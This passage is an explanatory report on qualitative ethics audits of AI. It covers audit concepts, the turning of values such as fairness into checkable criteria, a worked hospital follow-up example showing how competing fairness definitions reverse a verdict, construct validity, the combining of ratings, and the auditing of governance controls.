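# Qualitative Ethics Audits of AI: From Abstract Values to Evidence About Governance, Management and Design

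## What an ethics audit of an AI system is

An ethics audit of an AI system, or ethics-based audit, is a structured assessment of whether the system or the organisation behind it is consistent with stated ethical principles. For instance, a company may have promised that its hiring software will be fair and that a named person will answer for its mistakes. The auditor checks whether the company keeps these promises and reports the findings to people who can use them. Accounting firms, specialist consultancies, companies' own audit departments, academics and journalists all audit AI, but they mean different things by "audit".

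The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, "a hearing", and in Roman times it meant an official examination of accounts given aloud. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament began to require company directors to give investors audited financial statements. In the 1980s financial auditors widened their work from checking past transactions to examining how an organisation runs itself and where it might go wrong. Safety auditors, who inspect workplaces, food producers and airlines, have long relied on checklists and interviews. Social scientists adopted the word for a kind of field experiment. In the best-known case, researchers answered job advertisements with similar fictitious CVs, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. AI auditors have inherited both traditions,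 either testing a model's outputs as the experimenters did or examining the organisation as financial and safety auditors do.

### The parts of an audit

An audit has an auditor, an object, criteria, evidence, a conclusion and a recipient. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", with accountability as the aim. When they surveyed computing conferences for audit studies, they excluded papers that examined fairness in the abstract, because there was no real target and nobody was held to account. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, place more emphasis on the recipient, who may be the audited organisation, the public, a regulator or a court.

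The object of an audit can be a person, a unit of an organisation or a technical system. Evidence ranges from source code and test results to policies, minutes and what employees tell the auditor. A criterion is a stated condition against which the auditor judges that evidence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) requires conditions that an auditor can verify or observe, and that allow an unambiguous opinion based on evidence the auditor can obtain during the audit. "The company has appointed someone who is accountable for bias in this tool" might meet this requirement, but "The company takes bias seriously" would not. The conclusion is the auditor's opinion on whether the object meets the criteria, given with a stated degree of assurance.

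A code of conduct only supplies criteria, so publishing one is not an audit. Certification is also different from auditing, because a certificate is an official document in which a third party attests to some status. An audit can provide the grounds for a certificate, but an organisation may also audit itself for purely internal reasons without certifying anything.

### Ethics-based audits and their neighbours

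*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "ethics-based auditing" because "ethical auditing" could mean an audit conducted ethically. In this usage, the audit's criteria are ethical principles. These may come from an outside body, such as the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy states, or from the organisation being audited. In 2021, for example, the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to compare its use of AI with its own published principles.

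A legal compliance audit takes its criteria from statutes and regulations. Mökander and colleagues describe ethics-based auditing as "post-compliance", meaning that it concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond its legal duties. Suppose a bank promises in its AI principles that any customer can ask a human to reconsider an automated refusal. If no law grants that right, the promise falls outside a compliance audit, but an ethics-based auditor can still check whether the bank keeps it.

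Technical and process audits differ in what the auditor examines. A technical audit tests code, data or model outputs, while a process audit examines how an organisation builds, approves and oversees AI, without testing the model itself. "Ethics-based" describes the standard the auditor applies, so an ethics-based audit can be technical, as when a tester compares a system's error rates across groups, or a process audit, or both. Mökander uses "technical" more narrowly, for audits against engineering specifications such as accuracy and robustness. He treats technical, legal and ethics-based audits as a continuum, since auditors often need technical tests to show that a system complies with the law.

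The literature on AI governance separates the question of whether a system was built right from the question of whether it was the right system to build. A purely technical audit leaves out the second question. The first applies to the case of a woman whose job applications kept failing because vetting software had confused her with a namesake who had a criminal record, an error that better engineering could fix. The second applies to the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which drew a public outcry in 2020 because it had collected billions of images from social media without the users' consent. Making the system more accurate would not have answered that complaint.

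People also confuse audits with impact assessments and risk assessments. Lam and colleagues distinguish them by their results. An assessment yields something open-ended, such as a ranked list of possible harms, whereas an audit must end in a determination that others can act on, such as whether a system passed or failed. In financial auditing, a risk assessment is one step in planning the audit. But many of the AI auditors interviewed for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) used "audit" and "assessment" interchangeably, so a document's title does not reliably show whether anyone reached a verdict against stated criteria.

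### Who audits, and when

Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine, and external auditors come from outside it. Hired contractors are hard to place in this scheme. Costanza-Chock and colleagues handle them better with a finer division: internal teams conduct first-party audits, contractors conduct second-party audits, and people with no contractual tie to the target conduct third-party audits. Schiff and colleagues count contractors as external, while Birhane and colleagues count them as internal because a contract binds them to the target. Lam and colleagues accept them as external, even when the audited company pays the fee, if strict safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place. Readers of an audit report learn more from who chose and paid the auditor than from the label "internal" or "external".

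Two American hiring-software companies were criticized for how they presented audits of their systems. pymetrics paid two academics to examine its code and test its system on deliberately biased data, and several of its employees co-authored the resulting paper. Researchers objected in an open letter when the company marketed the work as a third-party audit. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, whose auditors reviewed documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of restricting access to the final report with a non-disclosure agreement.

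Internal auditors get the best access and can have problems fixed, but their employers rarely publish the findings, and, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?*, outsiders tend not to regard such audits as credible. Third-party auditors are free to publish but often cannot get access. Lack of access limits process audits more than technical ones. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had no contract with the maker of a risk score used in US courts, yet its journalists showed that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Nobody can read a company's committee minutes or question its engineers without the company's cooperation. Independence is also a matter of degree. Birhane and colleagues accept that a company's own employees can carry out an audit, provided that they are adequately separate from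 the people who built the system.

Auditors can audit a system before it goes into use (*ex ante*), during repeated rounds of design and limited release (*in media res*), or after wide adoption (*ex post*). An early audit takes place while the design is still easy to change, but there is little or no record of how the system behaves among real users. A late audit can draw on that record, but by then people may already have been harmed. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) sets out an external, *ex post* method, which it classifies as broadly ethics-based. The method relies mainly on interviews with the people running an AI project. Mökander and colleagues prefer continuous auditing alongside development, because systems that learn from new data can change after any single inspection.

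### Planning, performing and reporting

Schiff and colleagues interviewed 34 AI ethics auditors at 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. They found that AI ethics audits follow the same sequence as financial audits, from planning to performing to reporting. Nearly all the work the auditors described was for private companies, so the findings are weak evidence about audits by newspapers or campaign groups. Practice may also have changed since 2022.

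During planning, the auditor and the organisation negotiate which systems, principles and departments the audit will cover and how long it will last. Some auditors examined governance, meaning the structures and development processes around a whole set of AI systems, while others looked only at the data and performance of particular algorithms. An audit could last a few weeks or more than a year. The auditors mostly dealt with data scientists, engineers, executives and risk or compliance staff. They seldom dealt with the public or vulnerable groups, although academic and industry guidance almost always recommends involving them.

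Performing the audit means gathering evidence and judging it. The two main activities were identifying risks, using scorecards and questionnaires, and checking models for bias and other faults. Lam and colleagues describe a more formal version for an auditor who does not run the tests. The organisation submits documents against each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. The auditor then checks whether the evidence is true, for example by examining communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation during an interview, before reaching a final opinion.

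Reporting was the weakest stage. Almost every auditor in the interview study produced a technical report, but almost always for readers inside the organisation, and many had no specific measure of whether an audit had succeeded. Lam and colleagues, by contrast, want the auditor to publish at least the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. An auditor who reports only to the client may still do useful work, but that work is closer to consulting than to financial auditing, where the three stages come from and where investors as well as managers can read the results.

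### Why audits followed principles

Ethics audits of AI followed several years in which organisations wrote down their ethical principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI and found that 88% of them were released after 2016. Companies and government agencies issued the largest shares. The vocabulary overlapped a good deal. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, justice or fairness in 68, and responsibility in 60, but no principle appeared in all 84.

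The documents used the same words for different requirements. On fairness, some authors asked for bias to be removed from data, while others asked for respect for diversity, a right to appeal against decisions, or a fair distribution of AI's benefits. Few documents defined responsibility, and those that named a responsible party differed on whether it was developers, designers, institutions or industry. Some of the demands also conflict. Larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, for example, but they are hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their own data.

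Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the agreement was therefore more superficial than it looked. Fairness and dignity are essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can sincerely and rationally interpret them in conflicting ways, and the conflict becomes apparent only when someone has to act. He compared AI with medicine, where a similar list of principles has worked fairly well. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, and their long professional history, review committees, licensing boards and sanctions help them turn principles into rules for particular cases. AI developers had nothing comparable. He also argued that consensus on a principle does not justify the more specific rules derived from it, because each step from principle to rule needs its own argument.

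This gap between principles and practice left room for abuse. One form that Mökander and colleagues list is "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks whichever principles fit what it already does. The gap also left well-meaning people without guidance. Software developers told researchers that they thought ethics was important in principle but remote from the problems of their daily work.

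Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, proposed auditing as a way to connect ethical principles to practice, since an auditor cannot begin until somebody has said what the principle requires. They did not expect auditors to settle what fairness is. In their view, choosing between incompatible definitions remains a political question, and an audit can at most produce an imperfect answer that the organisation can defend in public. Two companies can therefore both pass a fairness audit even though their auditors checked quite different things. Most of the auditors in the 2022 interviews attributed their clients' interest in audits first to regulation, actual or expected, and then to reputation.

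### Numbers and statements

Once an organisation has defined fairness, an auditor can investigate it by measurement or by inquiry. Local Law 144 of 2021, a New York City law on automated hiring tools, illustrates both approaches. Its criteria are legal, but an auditor could use the same kinds of evidence to examine a company's own fairness principle.

The quantitative route runs through a metric. The law requires an independent auditor to assess whether a tool affects groups unequally, and the result takes the form of impact ratios:

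impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most favoured group

If a tool puts forward 60 of every 100 men who apply and 42 of every 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 42 ÷ 60, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination.

In a qualitative audit, the auditor checks statements against documents and interviews. Lam and colleagues, who work for or with a firm that sells these audits, added such statements to their criteria although the law does not require them. The company must have a party accountable for the risk of unequal impact, must have clearly defined that party's duties, and must show that the party carried them out before the audit. One sub-criterion requires evidence that the accountable party has real influence over product changes. An auditor might look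 for this evidence in a risk committee's charter and then ask its members what they have done.

The number depends on judgements of this kind more than it appears to. Someone had to decide whether "selected" means invited to interview or actually hired, and which applicants' data to use, and an auditor can ask for the reasons. Lam and colleagues give the example of a tool that displays candidates in pages, so that recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page. A ratio that ignores the order of the list could look acceptable while the harm continues, and the auditor is likely to learn about the page layout from a risk assessment or a conversation. Judgements of this kind also depend on the number. A committee with a charter and a veto may still oversee a tool that rejects women at a higher rate than men, and its members cannot report a disparity that nobody has measured. The rest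 of this report covers the qualitative route, which uses statements, interviews and documents.

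## Turning a value into something an auditor can check

An auditor who works from statements needs verifiable claims, which are statements whose likely truth people can assess with evidence and argument. An example is "In March the product board held back the tool until the team had retested it on older applicants". The auditor can request the minutes and the test results, and ask a board member what happened.

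Operationalisation turns a value into claims like the one about the board. It has six steps. The value is the general concern, here fairness. The criterion is a condition the organisation must meet, such as "the company tests every hiring tool on all age groups before release". An indicator is an observable sign of whether the company meets the criterion, such as a dated test report. The auditor then asks a question, such as who read the report before the release, and collects evidence to answer it. The last step is a rating of how far the evidence shows that the company meets the criterion. Every step requires a choice, and a different choice can reverse the verdict.

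### AstraZeneca's principles

AstraZeneca, the drug company that hired an outside auditor in 2021, had already taken some of these steps with its own principles. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent the audit. In November 2020, after internal workshops and consultations with outside experts, its board had published five principles for data and AI. The company then wrote a compliance document that divides each principle into more specific commitments, which are summarised below.

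| Principle | What the company commits itself to |
|---|---|
| Private and secure | Respecting privacy and keeping to the intended use of data; using systems designed for security |
| Explainable and transparent | Being open about where it uses AI and about the strengths and limits of its systems; stating assumptions clearly, documenting algorithms appropriately, keeping decisions explainable and managing unanticipated consequences |
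| Fair | Endeavouring to use "robust, inclusive datasets"; treating people and communities equitably in the design, process and outcomes of a system |
| Accountable | Matching governance to a system's impact and risk; anticipating and reducing bad consequences through testing, governance and procedures |
| Human-centric and socially beneficial | Having humans oversee systems and answer for their expected benefits; keeping governance in human hands; respecting dignity and autonomy |

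An auditor can begin to check some of these commitments. If the company says that it documents its algorithms, the auditor can at least ask to see the documents. The commitment to "robust, inclusive datasets" is harder to check. The company only says that it will endeavour to use them, so a team that tried and failed has still met the commitment. "Robust" could mean that a dataset is large, that it contains few errors, or that a model trained on it still works when a clinic buys new equipment. Whether a dataset is "inclusive" depends on the population it is compared with. If 70% of the patients in a dataset are men, it does not resemble the general population, but it may closely resemble the people who have the disease.

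Counting patients may not be enough either. Mökander and Floridi mention research that found racial bias in pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. A dataset could therefore include every ethnic group in the right proportion and still have less accurate readings for some of them.

An auditor therefore cannot check the commitment as it stands. A checkable version might read: "Before release, the project team compared the age, sex and ethnicity of the patients in the training data with those of people with the disease in the countries where the company will use the system. Where a group's share of the training data was less than four-fifths of its share of people with the disease in those countries, a named manager approved the release in writing and gave reasons." An auditor can ask for the comparison, recalculate one of the shares and interview the manager.

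The new wording leaves out the accuracy of the readings and most of what "robust" might mean, and someone would have to defend the choice of four-fifths. AstraZeneca also let each business area develop its own AI governance, provided it stayed in line with the published principles. Two areas could therefore choose different thresholds, and an auditor could not conclude from the principle alone that either was wrong.

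### Three accounts of the chain

In 2013, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy, a tool to help engineers with this kind of translation. *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) describes its three levels as values, norms and design requirements. A norm states what it means to respect a value in a given context. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2018) includes one of his examples, the design of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, one norm is that a hen should have enough living space, and one resulting requirement is a floor area of at least 450 cm² per hen.

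A designer can work down the hierarchy by asking what a value requires, or up it by asking what a requirement is for. An auditor can test a company's rules by working up. Suppose a company deletes chat logs after 30 days. The deletion records are evidence about the company's privacy principle if staff can explain how the rule protects privacy and why the limit is 30 days rather than 300, but they are little evidence of a commitment to privacy if the rule exists only to save storage costs.

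The henhouse example also shows how much of a value can be lost when it is turned into a requirement. An inspector can verify 450 cm² with a tape measure, but that area is smaller than a sheet of A4 paper. Living space may be an appropriate response to the value of animal welfare without being a sufficient one, and van de Poel's example also includes a norm about laying nests. When he presented the example in a lecture, someone in the audience asked whether a person who cares about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. He agreed that the question mattered morally but said that his approach did not cover it. An auditor who accepts an AI system's purpose as given, and checks only the requirements that follow from it, also leaves out the question of whether the system should be built.

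Before anyone can write norms, they have to settle what the value means. Van de Poel calls this conceptualisation and illustrates it with a health app that must respect privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible, anonymise it where possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, users must be able to decide who sees which data, and to change their minds. If privacy means that information should flow only where people find it fitting, as from patient to doctor but not to employer, the designers must establish those norms before building them into the app. An app that anonymises and deletes its data but gives users no say over it would pass an audit for secrecy but fail one for control. The Delft institute's post criticises the three-level diagram for omitting conceptualisation and proposes a fourth level for it.

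The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) comes closer to what an auditor needs. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung led the group of philosophers, computer scientists, engineers and social scientists. Its model has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. The indicators are questions, and the observables are graded answers, from which the auditor picks the one that fits the evidence. Under justice, for example, one criterion is participatory procedures, and one of its indicators is whether there is a mechanism for including the groups that a system affects. The best answer is "yes, on a regular basis", the next is that it happened only once, and the worst is "no".

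The group also insists that nobody can deduce one level from the one above it. People have to argue for each criterion and indicator, partly on the basis of values. For example, everyone may agree that a lake's water should be of good quality, but people who drink from the lake and people who fish in it need different things. A lower phosphate level is better for the drinking water than for the fish, so the same reading can count for or against the lake's quality, depending on how people use it. An auditor therefore can't show whether the lake is in a good state by reporting only the phosphate level.

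In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) discuss tests of generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. They adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, which also has four levels. The background concept is all the meanings people attach to a word such as "fairness". The systematized concept is one explicit definition, connected to things people can observe. The measurement instruments are the procedures and materials for applying that definition, and the measurements are the results.

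Wallach and colleagues' main example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers would first choose the groups and settle on a definition. Next, they would identify linguistic patterns that fit the definition, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and use the number of times each pattern occurs as an indicator. In the last stage, they would choose readers for the system's outputs and write their instructions. Wallach and colleagues use "operationalization" for this last stage alone, but in auditing the word usually covers every step from value to evidence.

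They keep the definition separate from the instrument so that more people can take part in the argument. Many patients and job applicants who could not criticise a scoring script could read a list of patterns and say what is missing. A disabled reader might point out, for example, that the list does not include calling disabled people "inspirational". The separation also prevents a problem that Wallach and colleagues find in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models. The tests came with only general definitions of a stereotype, so the paid workers who contributed to them had to rely on their own ideas, for example about whether a true generalisation counts. The same can happen in an audit based on interviews if two interviewers ask "Is this tool fair?" without an agreed definition, because they may collect answers to different questions.

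The three accounts line up roughly as follows.

| Step in an audit | Van de Poel | AI Ethics Impact Group | Wallach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Value | Value | Background concept |
| Criterion | Norm | Criterion | Systematized concept |
| Indicator | Design requirement | Indicator | Systematized concept |
| Question and evidence | No equivalent | Indicator, worded as a question | Measurement instrument, applied to data |
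| Rating | No equivalent | Observable | Measurement |

Van de Poel's upward question lets an auditor ask what an existing rule is for. The AI Ethics Impact Group adds graded answers and warns that every level involves a choice about values. Wallach and colleagues add a process they call interrogation, which checks whether the finished measurements reflect the concept. In practice, people often go back and change a definition after finding that the evidence for it is too expensive or does not exist.

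Official guidance can leave most of this work to the organisation. ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025), international standard 42005, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect people and societies. The contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025) shows that the section on benefits and harms covers accountability, transparency, fairness and discrimination, privacy, reliability, safety, explainability and environmental impact. The standard also includes an example assessment template. A hospital that follows the standard will know it has to consider fairness. But the standard is meant for organisations of every size and type, so it cannot specify what fairness means for that hospital's patients.

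### A worked example: ranking patients for follow-up

A hypothetical hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month and has enough nurses to telephone 200 of them afterwards. A tool ranks the patients by their risk of complications, and the nurses call the top 200. The hospital has promised that the tool will be fair. Of the 1,000 patients, 200 need an interpreter, and the staff worry that the tool may underestimate these patients' risk because their records contain less information.

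The auditor first agrees on a definition with the hospital and a group of patients: people with the same clinical need should have the same chance of a call, whatever language they speak. The auditor also records alternatives the hospital decided against, such as giving priority to patients who live alone.

The criterion based on this definition requires the hospital to calculate, at least every six months, what share of the patients who needed follow-up received a call, separately for those with and without an interpreter. If the lower share divided by the higher is less than 0.80, the hospital must correct the tool. The threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in American employment practice, and the hospital could reasonably have set a stricter one.

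The auditor looks for three indicators: a dated comparison that includes the hospital's definition of need, a decision by someone with the authority to change the tool, and a record of any change. In interviews, the auditor asks for events and names. "Which patients did you count as needing follow-up, and who decided that?" is more useful than "Do you check for bias?", because it is hard to answer no to the second question. The auditor also asks who saw the results, what they decided and what the team did next.

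The evidence is mixed. The hospital made its comparison on time, in March. A panel of doctors had read the records of all 1,000 patients and judged that 240 needed follow-up. Among these 240, the nurses had called 75% of those who did not need an interpreter but only 37.5% of those who did, a ratio of 0.50. According to the minutes, the quality committee noted the result and agreed to keep it under review. The lead data scientist says in an interview that the team has since corrected the tool, but the version log shows no change after January. When the auditor asks again, the data scientist says the correction is still only a plan.

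The auditor wrote the rating scale before seeing any of this:

| Rating | What the auditor must find |
|---|---|
| 5 | The hospital makes the comparison on time. Either the ratio is at least 0.80, or the hospital has corrected the tool and a new comparison confirms the improvement |
| 4 | The hospital has corrected the tool but has not yet made a new comparison |
| 3 | Someone with authority has ordered a correction, but the team has not made it |
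| 2 | The comparison shows a ratio below 0.80, and nobody has ordered a correction |
| 1 | There is no comparison |

The evidence supports a rating of 2. The AI Ethics Impact Group would probably be harsher, since it argues that checking a system for bias and then ignoring the result has the same effect as never checking. That is true for the patients who missed a call, but there is still some reason to keep ratings 1 and 2 separate, because this hospital already knows what it has to fix, while a hospital rated 1 would first have to find out.

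### The same calls, the opposite verdict

Suppose a second auditor instead defines fairness as every group of patients receiving its proportional share of the calls. The rest of the criterion, including its threshold and scale, is the same. The hospital's records for March contain both comparisons.

| | No interpreter | Interpreter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged | 800 | 200 | |
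| Patients called | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Patients who needed follow-up | 160 | 80 | |
| Of these, patients called | 120 (75%) | 30 (37.5%) | 0.50 |

Under the second definition the ratio is 1.00, so the hospital scores a 5. Neither auditor has made a mistake, and they agree about every fact.

Both definitions are defensible. Judging by need fits the purpose of the calls, which is to catch complications, and a healthy patient loses little by not getting one. Judging by share avoids relying on a diagnosis of who "needed" follow-up, which may itself be biased. If doctors tend to miss symptoms that patients describe through an interpreter, a definition based on the doctors' judgement will carry that error into the audit. In this hospital, the case for judging by need seems stronger because the doctors found more need among the patients with interpreters, and any symptoms they missed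 would only widen the gap. In a hospital where the doctors had found less need among those patients, an auditor would have more reason to distrust the diagnosis.

The hospital cannot escape the choice by improving the tool. Let *p* be the share of a group that needs follow-up, *t* the share of those patients who get a call, and *f* the share of the remaining patients who get one anyway. Then:

share of the group called = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

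Suppose the tool treats need the same way in both groups, so that *t* and *f* are the same for each. The difference between the shares called is then the difference between the two values of *p*, multiplied by (*t* − *f*). In the example, *p* is 20% for patients without an interpreter and 40% for patients with one, so the shares called can be equal only if *t* equals *f*, which means that patients who need a call are no more likely to get one than patients who do not. If the auditor demands exact equality, any tool that is useful to the nurses will therefore fail at least one of the two conditions.

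The AI Ethics Impact Group's own table has this problem. Under justice, the best answer to the question about bias in the training data is that the developers have ensured "demographic parity, equality of odds and opportunities". Demographic parity means equal shares of calls, and equality of odds means equal *t* and equal *f*. If the groups differ in need, no useful system can meet this criterion, however demanding and precise it looks. The group describes its tables as a work in progress that people would have to negotiate further before using them.

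*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that disputes of this kind are about values, even though they appear to be about mathematics. The two auditors disagree about what fairness is. If they agreed on that and differed only on how best to measure it, better data might settle the matter. Jacobs and Wallach want such disputes to be conducted openly, because the people a system affects most are unlikely to follow an argument made in formulas. An audit report should therefore give the definition, the reasons for it and the names of those who chose it next to the rating, so that a reader who sees "Fairness: 5" can tell that another reasonable auditor might have given a 2.

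### When a hospital meets the criterion but misses the value

Even people who agree on a definition can end up measuring something else. Social scientists call an abstract quality that can't be observed directly, such as need or fairness, a construct. Construct validity is the extent to which measurements capture the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree, which people have to support with reasons rather than simply tick off.

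Suppose the hospital cannot afford to have doctors read 1,000 records, so it counts patients as needing follow-up if their care in the past year cost more than a certain amount. Patients who need an interpreter have found it harder to get appointments, so fewer of them have passed that amount. The hospital counts 160 patients who don't need an interpreter and 40 who do, and the nurses called 75% of each group. The ratio is now 1.00, and the hospital earns a 5. Nobody has lied to the auditor and the arithmetic is correct, but the doctors would have found 80 patients who needed both an interpreter and a call, and the nurses called only 30 of them.

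This problem has arisen in software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, according to a study by Obermeyer and colleagues that Jacobs and Wallach discuss. Many of these programs used the cost of care as a measure of need. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. In one program, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, although racial disparities in health would suggest a higher share.

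Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, most of which an auditor can turn into checks. Face validity requires only that the measurements look plausible. The cost measure would probably pass, since very ill people tend to have expensive care. Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the construct and nothing else. The cost measure fails this test because it reflects access to care as well as health. An auditor could discover this without statistics, by asking a nurse or an interpreter which patients the cost figures would miss.

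Convergent validity is the extent to which a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, but that agreement can mislead. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, the American risk score that ProPublica investigated, which uses rearrest as its measure of reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but this would only show that the tools share a weakness, since the police arrest some innocent people and fail to arrest some guilty ones. Auditors who work with documents face a similar problem, because agreement between the policy, the minutes and the slides adds little evidence if they all come from the same three people.

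A measure lacks discriminant validity if it also picks up something it should not, as the cost measure picks up language. To check predictive validity, the auditor would test whether the measure predicts related facts that were not used to construct it, such as which patients return to the hospital as emergencies. Hypothesis validity is similar, and concerns whether the measurements agree with what people already know about the construct. Consequential validity covers the effects of measuring. If the hospital's managers care about the ratio, nurses might make very short calls to patients with interpreters, which would improve the ratio without improving care.

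The same gap can occur without numbers. Suppose a criterion requires the hospital to train its nurses to question the tool's ranking. Attendance sheets show that every nurse took the course, so the hospital meets the criterion. In interviews, however, the nurses say the software gives them no way to move a patient up the list. The criterion was reasonable, but it covered only their training, while the hospital's promise was about what they can do. An auditor might have noticed this by first testing the criterion on one ward.

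Validity is also different from reliability, which is the extent to which repeated measurements give the same result. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching almost certainly hadn't changed that much, so the measure was unreliable. In qualitative work, the most important kind of reliability is agreement between raters. If two auditors read the same hospital file separately and one gives a 2 and the other a 4, the descriptions on the scale are probably too vague. Agreement would not show that the criterion was a good one, though, since every competent auditor would give the hospital a 5 on the cost measure even though it is a poor criterion.

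Wallach and colleagues add that validity depends on context, so they want people to examine a measure afresh for each purpose. The AI Ethics Impact Group would instead let a system carry the same ratings wherever an organisation uses it. Software that predicts whether a convict will reoffend, for example, would get the same rating in parole hearings as in planning support after release. A regulator or user would then account for context by deciding how high a rating each use requires. This is workable for questions such as whether the developers documented the origin of their data, because the answer does not change from one use to the next. It is harder to defend for fairness. If the hospital sold its tool to a clinic where nearly every patient speaks through an interpreter, requiring a higher rating would not help, because the clinic could no longer learn much from the comparison behind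 the rating.

### Combining the ratings

An audit usually covers several criteria, and readers like a single result. Suppose an auditor rates two hospitals on data protection, documentation, staff training, complaint handling and equal access to follow-up calls. The first hospital receives a 4 on every criterion. The second receives 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1. Both average 4, but the lowest rating is 4 in the first hospital and 1 in the second, where nobody has ever compared access to calls between groups of patients.

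Averaging lets a strength in one area compensate for a weakness in another. This may be acceptable for school marks, the comparison the AI Ethics Impact Group uses, but excellent documentation doesn't help a patient who never gets a call. Averaging also assumes that the steps on the scale are equally large. In the hospital example, the step from 1 to 2 means someone has made a comparison, and the step from 4 to 5 means someone has confirmed a correction. There is no reason to think these two steps add the same amount of fairness.

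The AI Ethics Impact Group recommends minimum requirements instead, because it considers each indicator a necessary condition that no other indicator can make up for. In water quality ratings, for example, too much phosphate lowers the result however good the salt level is. Van de Poel describes a similar choice for designers facing conflicting values. They can put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, or set a threshold for each value and accept any design that meets them all.

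Minimum requirements suit an ethics audit better, but they make the choice of criteria more important. A single poor rating decides the result, so every criterion has to be worth failing an organisation for. If one criterion were whether staff can find the tool's manual on the intranet, a hospital with a missing link could get the same result as one that ignores a third of its patients. The auditor and the people affected should decide which criteria are indispensable before anyone collects evidence. Otherwise the organisation will be tempted to argue that whichever criterion it failed was minor.

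Reporting only the lowest rating also loses information. A hospital with 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 and a hospital with 1 on every criterion have the same minimum, although the second has far more to fix. The AI Ethics Impact Group also concedes that an organisation has little reason to improve one indicator when another determines its overall grade, and suggests adding a plus sign to the grade to reward those that do. Its proposed label, modelled on the energy labels on household appliances, avoids part of the problem by giving a separate letter for each of six values and no overall grade. An auditor can go further and print the rating for every criterion. Managers of the hospital with a single 1 could then see that they need to look at the follow-up calls, which they couldn't learn from an average of 4.

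## Auditing governance and management decisions

A process audit examines an organisation's governance and management decisions. Governance is the set of standing arrangements that determine who holds which role, which rules apply to every project, and where employees can take a concern that their own manager has dismissed (an escalation path). Management decisions are the particular choices people make within those arrangements, such as approving a release, accepting a less accurate tool because staff can explain its results, refusing to pay for another test, or buying a system from one supplier rather than another.

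Auditors can find evidence of governance in charters, policies and organisation charts, and evidence of management decisions in minutes, emails, budgets and contracts. They need both kinds because managers can ignore excellent rules. And if an organisation relies on careful managers without having rules, that care may end when those managers change jobs.

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had assigned an owner, a rating and a target level to each of its two AI-related risks, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). But both risks were rated above their targets. The ATO planned the same remedy for both, and for one risk the register gave a deadline of December 2024 while the treatment plan gave December 2027. When the auditors asked about the difference, the ATO said it expected both risks to reach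 an acceptable level by the time it completed its next data strategy, planned for 2029. In effect, managers had decided to accept the risks for several more years, a decision that the list of owners and targets did not show.

### Three questions about a control

A control is anything an organisation uses to limit a risk, such as a rule, a test, a sign-off or a committee. For example, a hospital's policy might require an AI board to approve every high-risk tool before staff use it on patients. An auditor can ask whether a control exists, whether people follow it and whether it achieves its aim.

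The auditor can find out whether the board exists, perhaps in an afternoon, by checking its charter for named members, a definition of "high-risk" and the power to refuse a tool.

Checking whether people follow the policy takes longer, and it is better to start from the tools in use than from the board's minutes. If purchasing records and software logs show that 12 high-risk tools went into use last year, and the minutes record nine reviews, then three tools never reached the board. An auditor could not have found this from the minutes alone. If two of the nine reviews took place after release, staff followed the policy for only seven of the 12 tools.

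Suppose a board meant to keep harmful AI tools away from patients approved all nine tools it reviewed exactly as the teams submitted them. The teams may have prepared well, or the board may approve everything it receives. To investigate, the auditor can read the papers on one tool, ask board members what worried them about it, and look for any conditions the board imposed and proof that the team met them. Even if the team met the conditions, they might do nothing for patients, so the auditor needs test results or patient records, as well as minutes, to see what the tools do.

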